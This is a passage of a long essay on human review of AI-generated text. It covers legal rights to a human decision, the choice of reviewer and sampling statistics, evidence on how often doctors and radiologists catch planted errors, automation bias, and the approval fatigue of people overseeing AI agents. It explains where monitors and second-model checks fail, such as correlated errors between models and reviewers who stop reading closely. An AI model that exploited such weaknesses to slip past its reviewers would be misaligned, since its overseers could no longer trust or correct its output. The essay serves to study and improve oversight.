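His evidence on accuracy is less relevant. A probation officer who overrides a risk score replaces a forecast with a hunch, and nobody can check either until later. The reviewer in the benefits office is checking whether a woman attended two appointments, which the reviewer can look up. The reviewer may still miss the error, but has a much better chance of correcting it than the probation officer has of improving on the forecast.

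"Well-calibrated" is also harder to define for prose, since no single figure measures everything that might be wrong with a page. Huq's proposal has to be more modest here. The office would specify which errors would change a decision and publish how often they occur.

The office also cannot assume that someone has built good reasons into the system. The designers of a fraud detector choose what it predicts and which facts it uses, whereas the developer of a general-purpose language model never decided what should count as a missed assessment. The office can put its own definition in the instructions, but it would have to test whether the model follows them.

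The laptop example applies when a model writes "she missed her assessments" about the woman because files like hers often contain that sentence. The sentence might be true, but the model would have written it even if she had attended. Police reports, medical notes and case summaries mostly describe the past, and people use them to assign blame or refuse help. Huq's small exception therefore covers a large share of the generated text that institutions use to make decisions. A reviewer can supply the missing evidence by checking the sentence against the attendance record, but not by deciding that it sounds plausible.

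Huq also thinks that machines should not make decisions with an ethical element, at least until someone finds a way to settle moral questions by machine. He presents this as a technical limit rather than a right. In 2020 an office was unlikely to break this rule by accident, because a fraud detector can't give an opinion on whether a claimant deserves a hardship payment. Now a caseworker can ask a language model that question and get a fluent answer. An institution that followed Huq would have to forbid caseworkers to rely on such answers, which for the claimant would be much like a right to exclude machines from the decision.

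### A better decision, a new human right or a failed one

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, by the law professor Cary Coglianese, endorses Huq's analysis and predicts that people may eventually demand a right to decisions by machines. Coglianese notes that many people already like services that involve no human. Customers who use eBay's automated dispute-resolution system are more likely to return to the site than customers who never have a dispute. He also mentions people who wait years for a government agency to decide their cases.

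His prediction is easy to believe for a simple claim that has waited three years. The eBay example is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a dissatisfied buyer can shop elsewhere, while the disabled woman has only one benefits office. People who pursue a dispute may also be regular customers who would have come back anyway.

Yuval Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, argues that the right to a human decision is becoming a universal human right. Everyone would then hold it, no one could revoke it, and states would have to respect it and protect people from companies that violate it. He points to its spread beyond Europe. A 2021 Chinese law lets people reject fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, some American states include a version in their consumer laws, and an African Union convention with a similar right came into force in June 2023.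 Shany also lists the moral arguments that lawmakers have used, including objections to arbitrary power, discrimination, people's exclusion from decisions about them, and the replacement of human beings by their "data shadows".

The right could still produce worse decisions, even though the number of laws shows that the idea is popular. Shany observes that the laws differ on which decisions they cover, how much a person must do, and whether the right is a ban, an opt-out or an appeal. A state could sign a treaty recognising the right and provide only an appeal that takes two years. He suggests that the UN Human Rights Council or General Assembly could specify what the right includes.

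Huq had already rejected several of Shany's moral arguments. However, he finds only that no single ground can support a general right, which leaves room for a narrower right that rests on several grounds at once. Susienka's later account of recognition respect is also more specific than the bare appeals to dignity that Huq set aside. The disabled woman has information that the system lacks, she could lose her home if she is refused, and the dispute is about something she allegedly did. Together, these facts make a good case for letting her contest the decision before a person, even if none of them would justify a human decision on every parking permit.

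In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Jeremias Adams-Prassl concludes that the existing right, set out in Article 22, has failed to achieve any of its aims, from accurate decisions to the protection of dignity. He argues that the law should support human agency before, after and above the loop, and give people other ways to influence and contest automated decisions.

In the benefits office, a manager above the loop could forbid the system to make statements about attendance that it cannot link to a record. After the decision, a reviewer with the full file could reopen the claim. The office could also have sent the claimant the summary before deciding and given her a week to reply, so that she could correct the line about the assessments herself.

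## Choosing who checks, when and how much

The disabled claimant would have needed only a minute to correct the line about missed assessments, because she knew she had gone to both. Her caseworker would have had to search the file, and a colleague from another team might not have known which records to open. The choice of reviewer affects how long a check takes and what it catches. An institution also has to choose whether people check items before or after release, whether they read every item or a sample, and whether software screens the items first.

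### The author, a colleague or a specialist

In *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Christoph Trattner (2026) asked three Norwegian news organisations how much work their human checks take. Trattner directs a research centre on media technology at the University of Bergen. Two of the organisations, Schibsted Media and its newspaper Bergens Tidende, help fund the centre, and he is preparing a grant application with the third, the small local paper Fjell-Ljom. None of them had measured the time, so the figures are estimates.

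Bergens Tidende publishes 15 to 20 stories a day written by its own reporters. AI then writes a short version of each, which the reporter checks before an editor does. The paper's development editor estimates that a reporter who knows the story can check the short version in about two minutes at most, and sometimes in a few seconds. He estimates that the editor's check takes another one or two minutes, and that a reporter would need three to five minutes to write the short version herself.

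Together the two checks could take four minutes, which is longer than the quickest handwritten version. But an editor may also read handwritten summaries, in which case her minute or two should be added to both times. The reporter then saves between one and almost five minutes a story, or between 20 and almost 100 minutes on 20 stories. The development editor also guesses that one short version in ten needs a fix. If reporters rewrote those two a day from scratch, at five minutes each, they would still save at least ten minutes, though that is a small saving. Saving close to 100 minutes would require checks that take a few seconds, which is hardly enough time to read a summary.

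Trattner contrasts the newsroom with offices. In a survey of 3,200 employees by the software company Workday, people spent nearly 40% of the time AI saved them on rework. In another, by researchers at BetterUp and Stanford, 1,150 US employees estimated that it took nearly two hours to deal with each piece of "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't. Trattner's explanation is that an office reviewer often has to find out what a right answer would look like, while the reporter already knows. The surveys can't confirm this, because they covered longer documents. Trattner also accepts that a narrow task may simply produce fewer errors. A member of Schibsted's AI unit told him that hallucinations were "surprisingly common" in generated content, but the editor at Bergens Tidende said they almost never occurred in the summaries.

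Authors can also miss problems in AI summaries of their own work. A reporter who got the mayor's age wrong in her story will approve a summary that repeats the error. She may also overlook a vague sentence because she already knows what it is supposed to mean. A colleague is more likely to notice both problems, provided he has her notes and enough time to check the summary against them.

Some faults require a specialist. For example, the EDPS says that a person without training in radiology may be unable to supervise a system that looks for disease in MRI scans. Specialists are expensive, so it makes sense to send them only the parts that need them. In *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026), an audit of insurers' web pages, a human reviewer examines the quotation, its context, the legal or medical source and the counterargument before anyone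 makes a public claim about a page, and a lawyer or doctor joins when the case requires it. Similarly, if a health department's text covers both tablets and bus routes, a doctor could check the paragraphs about tablets and someone else could check the bus routes.

### When a second reviewer helps

Two people can review in sequence or in parallel. In sequence, one decides and the other confirms or challenges the decision, as at Bergens Tidende. In parallel, each judges the item without knowing what the other thinks. The EDPS prefers sequential review where there is time to deliberate, but notes that parallel review keeps one reviewer's opinion from influencing the other's. Parallel review needs someone to settle disagreements.

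The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how far the two miss the same errors. Suppose a newsroom produces 20 summaries a day and one in ten needs a fix, which makes two faulty items. If the reporter catches 70% of the faults, an average of 0.6 a day slip past her. (The 70% is invented, and experiments with real reviewers give widely differing rates.) If the editor also catches 70%, and is just as likely to catch a fault that the reporter missed as any other, the number that slip past both is

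2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.18 a day,

or about one a week. If the editor misses exactly the faults that the reporter missed, 0.6 a day still slip through, or three a week, and the second check has caught nothing.

Real pairs probably fall between these figures, since a smooth sentence with a wrong date can fool both people for the same reason. The newsroom can reduce the overlap, for example by having the reporter compare the summary with her story while the editor checks names and numbers against outside sources. At Bergens Tidende, most of the faults are clumsy grammar or a missed main point, so 0.6 a day would mean fewer than three harmful errors a week. As far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake in one of these summaries.

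### Before or after release

In September 2023 VG, Norway's largest newspaper, published an AI summary stating that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot. In fact he had been photographed posing as a Viking, and the model had misinterpreted one word. According to Social Europe's *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*, newsrooms responded by having a person check AI output before publication.

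The *New York Times* is testing AI-written summaries with a small group of users, who see them alongside extracts and links when they search the paper's site. *New York Times tester KI-sammendrag i søk* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026) relays this from a report by the news site Semafor. No journalist or editor checks the summaries before readers see them, which Semafor calls a first for the newsroom. The staff union wants its contract to include safeguards such as mandatory human review, and its leader says AI summaries have contained embarrassing mistakes every time a newsroom has used them.

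If the software writes a new summary for each search, an editor couldn't approve it first without making the reader wait. The paper could instead have editors prepare answers to the most common searches, or have the software return only extracts and links when someone asks about a living person or a medical treatment.

Checking after release works if the reviewer gets there before most of the harm. If most of a story's readers see it on the first day, an editor who checks it the next morning is too late for most of them. A benefits office has more time if its letter stops a payment in three weeks. A reviewer who reads the letter within a week can catch a mistake before the claimant loses any money, though she will have had a bad few days. A letter that cancels tomorrow's operation needs a check before it goes out.

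Waiting for approval can also do harm. If a river is rising, residents need the flood warning now, even with a spelling mistake in it. A city can avoid some of the delay by approving the wording in advance and leaving only the street names and times for the duty officer to check.

### Every item or a sample

A reviewer who reads every item can fix each mistake she finds, while one who reads only a sample mostly learns how often the system makes mistakes.

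Lijo's rule for when an office can stop checking also shows how to interpret a sample with no errors. If n random items contain no errors, the office can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below an upper limit of about 3/n, or 1% for 300 items. If 1% of the office's letters were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher error rate would make this even less likely. A single error in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

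A limit of 1% on the error rate may still be too high. An office that sends 50,000 letters a year could find no errors in its sample and still send 500 faulty letters.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and tells researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for the harm. The same caution applies to letters. If the reviewer catches only 70% of faults and finds none in 300 letters, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 1.4%, rather than 1%.

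An office can estimate its reviewers' detection rate by planting errors in the work they check. Airports use software that inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she spotted them. The EDPS suggests this technique for keeping people alert when real failures are rare. A benefits office could add 20 letters with known mistakes to a reviewer's work over a month, provided it can reliably stop them from being mailed. If the reviewer catches 14, her detection rate is roughly 70%, at least for the kinds of mistakes the office planted.

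The result of a sample also applies only to the system that was sampled, so if the supplier replaces the model, the office has to start counting again. Lillegjære and Vold (2026) explain in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* that Fjell-Ljom runs its model on its own computer, so the model changes only when the editors change it. The two have used AI on hundreds of stories since January, but admit that they have not yet built a fixed set of tests to rerun after each change.

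Sampling is harder to defend when the items affect individuals. The EDPS points out that reviewers usually find the error after it has taken effect, and that people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices. The overall error rate can also be low even when the system works badly for one group. Suppose only 15 of the 300 letters went to claimants who had applied through an interpreter. Even if reviewers found no errors in those 15, the error rate for such claimants could be as high as 18%. To estimate that rate more precisely, the office has to sample more letters from that group.

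### Spending limited review time

Some systems report how confident they are in each answer, and it is tempting to check only the doubtful ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that this can under-represent the errors in confident answers. Suppose a system marks 900 of 1,000 letters as confident and 100 as doubtful. The office checks 50 of each and finds one fault among the confident letters (2%) and ten among the doubtful ones (20%). It would be wrong to add these up and report an error rate of 11%, because the doubtful letters are only a tenth of the total. The correct estimate is

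0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%,

or 38 faulty letters. About 18 of them are in the confident group, and an office that read only the doubtful letters would miss them all.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the priority for reviewing an item should depend on how much an error would matter, whether the reviewer can do anything about it, and how much effort the review takes, as well as on the risk of error. For example, a letter may contain a doubtful figure that the reviewer can't check because she has no access to the accounts. She would do more good checking a letter with a less doubtful date that she can look up. When reviewers could check 20% of items in the paper's benchmark, ranking by all these factors did about as well as ranking by risk alone on one test of exposure to wrong answers. It did better on another, but that result depends on the paper's assumptions about which types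 of error reviewers can fix.

### Letting software check first

VG publishes about 200 articles a day, and an AI model proposes headlines, search terms and similar details for them. A second model checks the suggestions. In October 2026, across all the newsrooms using the system, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts, according to Trattner. A journalist then checks the suggestions that pass, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

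The rejection rate is not an error rate, because some rejected headlines may have been fine and some bad ones probably got through. To estimate the error rate, a newsroom would need people to check a random sample of both rejected and accepted headlines.

A pre-check helps most when it catches errors that people miss. In the newsroom with two faulty summaries a day, software that removed one of them at random would halve the number the reporter misses, from 0.6 to 0.3 a day. If it caught only faults that she would have spotted anyway, she would still miss 0.6 a day, and the newsroom would save only the time she had spent correcting those faults. She might even miss more if she read less carefully because the software had already checked the text.

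A second model may also share the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree 33% of the time.

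Buying the second model from another company may help a little. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, 52.2% of the defects found by either of two reviews were found by both when the same model did the reviews. The overlap was between 37% and 46% when different models did them, so a different model contributed somewhat more new findings. The paper describes this overlap but does not test whether the models' errors are related. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judging the quality of other models' answers were about as likely to share errors across companies as within one. Approval of the same letter by three models is therefore weaker evidence than three independent opinions.

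A narrow check against a source is more promising than a general request to look for mistakes. When Fjell-Ljom asked its model to summarise the minutes of a meeting, the model several times produced quotations, though the minutes contained none. Their content wasn't exactly wrong, but nobody had said the words. The editors reduced the problem by adding a step in which the model checks the quotations in its own answer. An ordinary search could do this too, by looking for each quotation in the minutes and flagging any it can't find. Lillegjære and Vold say they prefer fixed rules to generative AI wherever such rules will do, and that a person makes the decision if a task calls for journalistic judgment or an error would have serious consequences.

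Software can also be used to select which items people read. In the German insurance audit, one model set aside lower-priority pages and another examined the rest before human reviewers settled individual cases. An institution that works this way needs to read a random sample of the pages set aside, because otherwise it won't discover faults in the sorting model.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a way to combine the two kinds of review with less human work. A model rates many items, people rate a carefully chosen subset, and the office uses the difference between the ratings to correct the overall estimate. The office needs fewer human reviews when the model's ratings predict the human ones better, but it always needs some because the model's ratings mean little until people have checked them.

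### Reviewers' workload

Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, draw on an industry panel they held for business students to describe what can happen when an institution budgets for an AI system but not for reviewers. The person who drafted a report used to do about 80% of the work, and the reviewer did the rest. With AI, the drafter does less than 20%. A drafter who knows little about the subject can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then spends hours correcting and rewriting it.

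These are the impressions of people in the industry, and the percentages alone don't show that reviewers have more work. If a report used to take eight hours to draft and two to review, and AI cuts the drafting to half an hour, review rises from 20% to 80% of the total time, even though the reviewer still spends two hours on it. Her workload grows if the drafts are worse or there are more of them, and four such reports would fill an eight-hour day.

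Tate and Yang say that reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go". Others burn out and leave, and the junior colleagues who replace them are more likely to trust the text and approve it quickly. Companies that have stopped hiring juniors may eventually have nobody to promote to reviewer.

A manager can predict some of this with simple multiplication. If a caseworker has to review ninety files a week and each takes 25 minutes to read properly, she needs 37.5 hours, which is her entire week. If the manager gives her ten hours, she has less than seven minutes a file. He can hire more reviewers, generate fewer letters or decide openly that some kinds of letter will go out unread. If he does none of these, she will probably still sign all ninety, and the office will record that a person reviewed every file.

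Extra review also takes time from people who aren't official reviewers. In a poll of more than 2,000 American workers cited by Social Europe, 57% of managers said they'd already had to fix or redo work by colleagues who relied too heavily on AI. An institution that counts only its official reviewers' hours will overestimate what the system saves.

### Matching the review to the reason

These time-saving techniques all help prevent errors, the first reason for oversight, but most do little for the other three. A second model can catch a wrong date in a refusal letter, but it can't be held responsible for the letter or give the claimant a person's attention.

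Where the reason for checking is a legal right, the institution first has to establish whether the output counts as a decision about someone. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says that using generative AI to summarise a meeting is unlikely, in most cases, to have the legal or similarly significant effect that triggers the rules on automated decision-making. Where the rules do apply, the reviewer needs training in how the system works and where it fails, according to a summary of the draft by the legal blog Inside Privacy. Designing the system doesn't count as taking part in the decision, because the design came before any actual case.

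| Reason for oversight | Who must do the review | Is a sample enough? | Does a better model remove the need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing errors | Someone who can recognise the faults, has the source material and can fix them | Yes, if the error rate is low enough that reading everything costs more than it saves | Yes, once the harm prevented is worth less than the check |
| Keeping someone answerable | Someone who can explain the item, or a signatory with real control over how the office produces it | Often, but not where people can reasonably ask for the reasons behind a particular sentence | No, since even a rare error needs an explanation |
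| Respecting dignity | The person who owes the duty, such as the patient's doctor or the defendant's judge | No, because everyone outside the sample goes without that person's attention | No, because the objection holds even when the output is correct |
| Honouring a right to a human decision | A trained person with the full file and the power to change the result | No, although a right to contest requires a review only for those who ask | No, unless the law changes |

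## Whether reviewers catch the errors

People who write policies requiring human oversight tend to assume that reviewers will catch a high share of the errors. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found that they rest on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If the assumption is false, he argued, the policies do harm, because they give officials a false sense of security about faulty tools and let agencies and suppliers escape blame. Green wanted governments to rely mainly on institutional oversight.

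Green wrote before ChatGPT, about algorithms that help governments make decisions, so he did not address how well people check a generated letter or medical note. Researchers have since found that people catch between about a third and almost nine in ten of the errors in text.

### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, a role close to a reviewer's.

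To combine results on different scales, the researchers used g, the difference between two average performances in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The loss was concentrated in decision tasks, where people chose from fixed options (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as a text, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.19), but that figure comes from only 34 results and its margin of error includes zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

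The result depended more on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. Across all the experiments, the combination did better than either alone when people were better (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, while together they reached 69%. With photographs of birds, people reached 81% and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

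The figures don't support Wilson and colleagues' inference that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. The −0.54 compares the combination of people and AI with the AI alone. Where the AI was better than people, the combination did much better than people alone (g = 0.74). The −0.54 is still a concern for an institution that keeps a reviewer only to prevent errors, because it suggests that she may be making a good system's results worse.

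*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial in which access to a language model did little to improve doctors' diagnoses. Fifty doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Those with access to the model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

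These results come from older systems, and most of the systems in the meta-analysis did not generate content. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis only for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also covered AI alone, they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so mistakes may remain.

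The averages mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, so a gain could just mean that people finished sooner. To measure what share of errors reviewers catch, a researcher has to know where the errors are, and so usually plants them.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors removed the errors before "sending" the replies. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one doctor fixed all four.

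Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelt the name of a drug, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged this last error.

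At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. So for every error, at least a fifth of the doctors edited the draft but left the error in. A manager who judged reviews by the number of edits would have counted these doctors as careful. Most of the doctors also said they trusted the drafts (90%) and thought them safe to use (75%).

The study was small, and the patients were fictitious, so the doctors couldn't draw on what they knew about a particular person. All of them worked from drafts, so nobody can tell how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing the reply themselves. But the simulation may also have overstated how well doctors catch errors. Four of the 18 drafts were faulty, and doctors may be less alert if errors are rarer in practice. The researchers suspected that the run of sound drafts had made the doctors less attentive.

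An earlier simulation suggests that AI drafts can also mislead doctors by influencing what they write. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* reports that replies doctors wrote without AI differed in content from both the AI drafts and the replies they wrote with a draft's help. The drafts' errors mostly concerned how urgent a case was rather than medical facts. A doctor who starts from a draft that understates the urgency may understate it too.

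If reviewers catch only a third of errors, checking may not be worthwhile. In the invented office with a 5% error rate, that detection rate would reduce the benefit of a check from 6 units to 3.3, less than the 4 units the check uses.

### Why some reviewers catch far more

Gertz and colleagues planted errors in 200 radiology reports, including omissions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, GPT-4 caught 82.7%, and less senior specialists and trainees caught 80.0%. The fastest person took 25 seconds per report, while GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds.

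The radiologists had been asked to find errors, whereas the primary care doctors were trying to answer 18 patients. A reader can also notice some of the errors in the reports, such as a misspelling, from the text alone. The doctors could have spotted the misspelt drug that way, but to catch the error about the child's illness, they had to diagnose the child themselves and then notice that the draft gave a different diagnosis.

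Review has worked well on dictated notes too. *For the Record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors are often similar-sounding words that make no sense in the sentence, which are easier to notice than fluent fabrications. The paper adds that omissions may be particularly hard to identify.

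AI systems also have difficulty detecting omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were places where he had deleted information. He did not measure false alarms, so a system that flagged nearly everything could have scored well.

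Expertise reduces the effect of wrong suggestions on reviewers but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while looking at ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The radiologists were choosing a category, so the figures don't apply directly to reviewing prose. Still, a hospital can't assume that its best specialist will judge a case as well with a generated report as she would without one.

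Another study, of 223 health professionals, likewise found that wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below what people achieved without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which cites the study, also reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to check. An institution can act on this by making checks easier, for instance by opening the patient's record beside the draft.

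### Reviewing against the clock

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks, scrolling and keystrokes of 77 people working with a chatbot under a time limit. The participants, mostly young adults, solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. The researchers had planted plausible false statements in the chatbot's answers and measured how far these affected the work participants handed in.

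People who resisted the false statements tended to read the task carefully before starting, and edited what they pasted. Those who accepted them often skipped that first reading, copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot's answers. Some hesitated over a false statement but asked the chatbot that had produced it, instead of checking the article or a search engine, and then accepted it.

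These are correlations, so making a careless reader scroll more slowly might achieve nothing. The participants were also told to use the chatbot, and the researchers set the tasks so that people would need its help to finish in time. A reviewer with ninety files a week is in a similar position, though, because she can't get through them without relying on the summaries.

Reviewers may not use better tools when time is short. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that breaks an AI system's answer about research papers into separate claims and shows the evidence for each. One participant said the time limit made them rely on the AI more and spend less time checking. The system's slow responses put off other participants. An institution that buys such a tool and cuts reviewers' hours because of it may get less checking than before.

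### Recognising generated content is a different skill

People are bad at telling whether a machine wrote something. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether self-descriptions were written by humans or AI. They were right 50% to 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55%. Readers of poetry were right 46.6% of the time, and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. People who use language models for writing every day do much better, at least with non-fiction.

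Professional knowledge may help a little. In a study included in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, 49 health professionals looked at ten replies to patients by GPT and ten by doctors. They correctly identified 73% of GPT's replies but only 50% of the doctors', or 61.5% overall.

These rates are for text and can't be applied to pictures, voices or music. A viewer may look for distorted hands and a listener for missing breaths, but such clues can disappear when a company releases a new generator. A music editor who believes she can hear a synthetic singer should test herself on a few dozen clips, half real and half synthetic, while somebody else keeps the answers. If she gets only about half right, she should ask for the session recording every time.

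Even a perfect score on a test of recognizing AI-generated material wouldn't show that a reviewer can find errors in it. One person may see that AI wrote a leaflet but overlook that it lists nine libraries instead of five. Another may mistake a generated picture of a nurse for a photograph but notice that the blood pressure cuff is wrapped over a coat sleeve. Reviewers inside an institution usually know that the item is generated. Recognition matters more to picture editors who receive material from strangers, and to listeners and viewers someone is trying to deceive.

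### Does checking mean doing the work again?

Relins and Birks have a more basic objection to relying on reviewers. When a police officer supervised a risk score, they argue, the work was sensibly divided. The tool did a calculation, and the officer added what she knew about the person and made the decision, without being expected to repeat the calculation. A generative tool does the analysis that was her part of the work, so she can verify it only by doing the analysis herself. They conclude that a police force cannot have both the full time saving and proper review.

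*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real-world pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, and nearly all the drafts they used needed edits. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, which found that drafts often missed clinical context and might add editing work. However, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that some doctors say drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages.

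That last figure is an impression, and time savings are hard to interpret unless someone also counts the errors. If doctors save a quarter of their time but miss two-thirds of the faulty drafts, part of the saving may come from checks they no longer do.

Relins and Birks argue that a document's stakes depend on who uses it later, which makes it hard for a police force to save time by properly reviewing only "high-stakes" documents. A summary of an incident looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether someone needs protection.

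Their argument is weakest when the reviewer already knows the material, as the Norwegian reporters do when they check summaries of their own stories, or an officer does when she checks a report on an interview she has just conducted. The 2024 meta-analysis is consistent with this, since it found that people added the most on tasks they did better than the machine.

A doctor who was at the visit can also find omissions in an AI-written note that a stranger can't. In a pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes of their own visits and rated 356 of them for wrongly included material, omissions, fabrications and bias. But these ratings cover only the errors the doctors noticed, and a doctor who has forgotten a patient's remark won't notice that the note omits it.

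Correcting a draft also takes time, even when the clinician knows the visit well. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, a doctor who types a short note in three minutes would lose time by using the scribe, while one who normally takes ten would still save more than half her time.

Relins and Birks have a stronger argument when the output is a summary of hundreds of intelligence reports that no single officer has read. They recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have the methods and findings to show how it behaves in particular policing tasks. They want this evidence before deployment because a force will find it hard to withdraw a system after spending money on it, promising savings and letting its staff come to depend on it.

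A pause is reasonable for the intelligence summary, and a force could use it to gather the missing evidence by running the system on closed cases whose facts officers have established. A pause is harder to justify for a report on an interview that the reviewing officer conducted that morning. Relins and Birks could answer that the two uses are hard to separate, because an officer who has the software for one can get the other by typing a new instruction. A force that wanted to permit only the interview report would have to restrict what the software accepts and check that the restriction works.

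### Agents and their overseers

Knowing the material helps less when an AI agent does a long task by itself, because the agent creates new material that the overseer hasn't seen. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at it. An agent produces plans, intermediate results and requests for permission faster than anyone can read them. Its user has to pursue her own goal, judge whether each step is safe and foresee the consequences. After many requests she develops "approval fatigue" and stops paying close attention to what she approves.

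Reviewers may fall back on shortcuts. Mitchell and her co-authors cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed code was correct because it had passed its tests.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term problem, which she called an irony of automation. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to step in when it fails. Someone who has always used an agent may never learn the skill at all, which is also a worry about young lawyers. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and Mitchell and her co-authors warn that careless approvals could therefore teach the next model to produce work that careless people approve.

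This position paper takes much of its evidence on lost skill from other kinds of automation or from early studies. It makes a good case that pressing an approval button can wear people out, but it doesn't show how quickly this happens. It proposes that developers add deliberate pauses at important steps, and that employers rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and have them keep practising the work. An office could start by asking an agent's overseer to do one task in twenty herself, which would also show whether she can still do the work.

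### Measures that people have tested

**Forming a view first.** *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) compared people who had a language model from the start of an essay task with people who began alone. When time was short, those with early access wrote better essays. With enough time, they wrote worse ones, though this was only a trend, and they remembered less of the material they were given than people without the model. Also with enough time, people who started alone and used the model later were less one-sided than people who never had it.

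The experiment tested essays and did not measure error detection. But a reviewer who remembers less of the file has less to compare the draft with, so it makes sense for a caseworker to note her own conclusion before opening a generated one. The results also suggest that the rule will help little if a manager allows seven minutes a file.

**Links to the source.** Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. Some participants had the full article, some saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and some got a language model's explanation of why the answer was right.

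People with the three paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as people with the full article, and took less time. People with the explanation were also quick but caught fewer errors. The full article may still be better for complex answers, because three paragraphs can leave out a qualification that appears elsewhere. The researchers had a model invent the wrong answers and edited them to resemble the right ones, so people couldn't rely on clumsy wording to find them.

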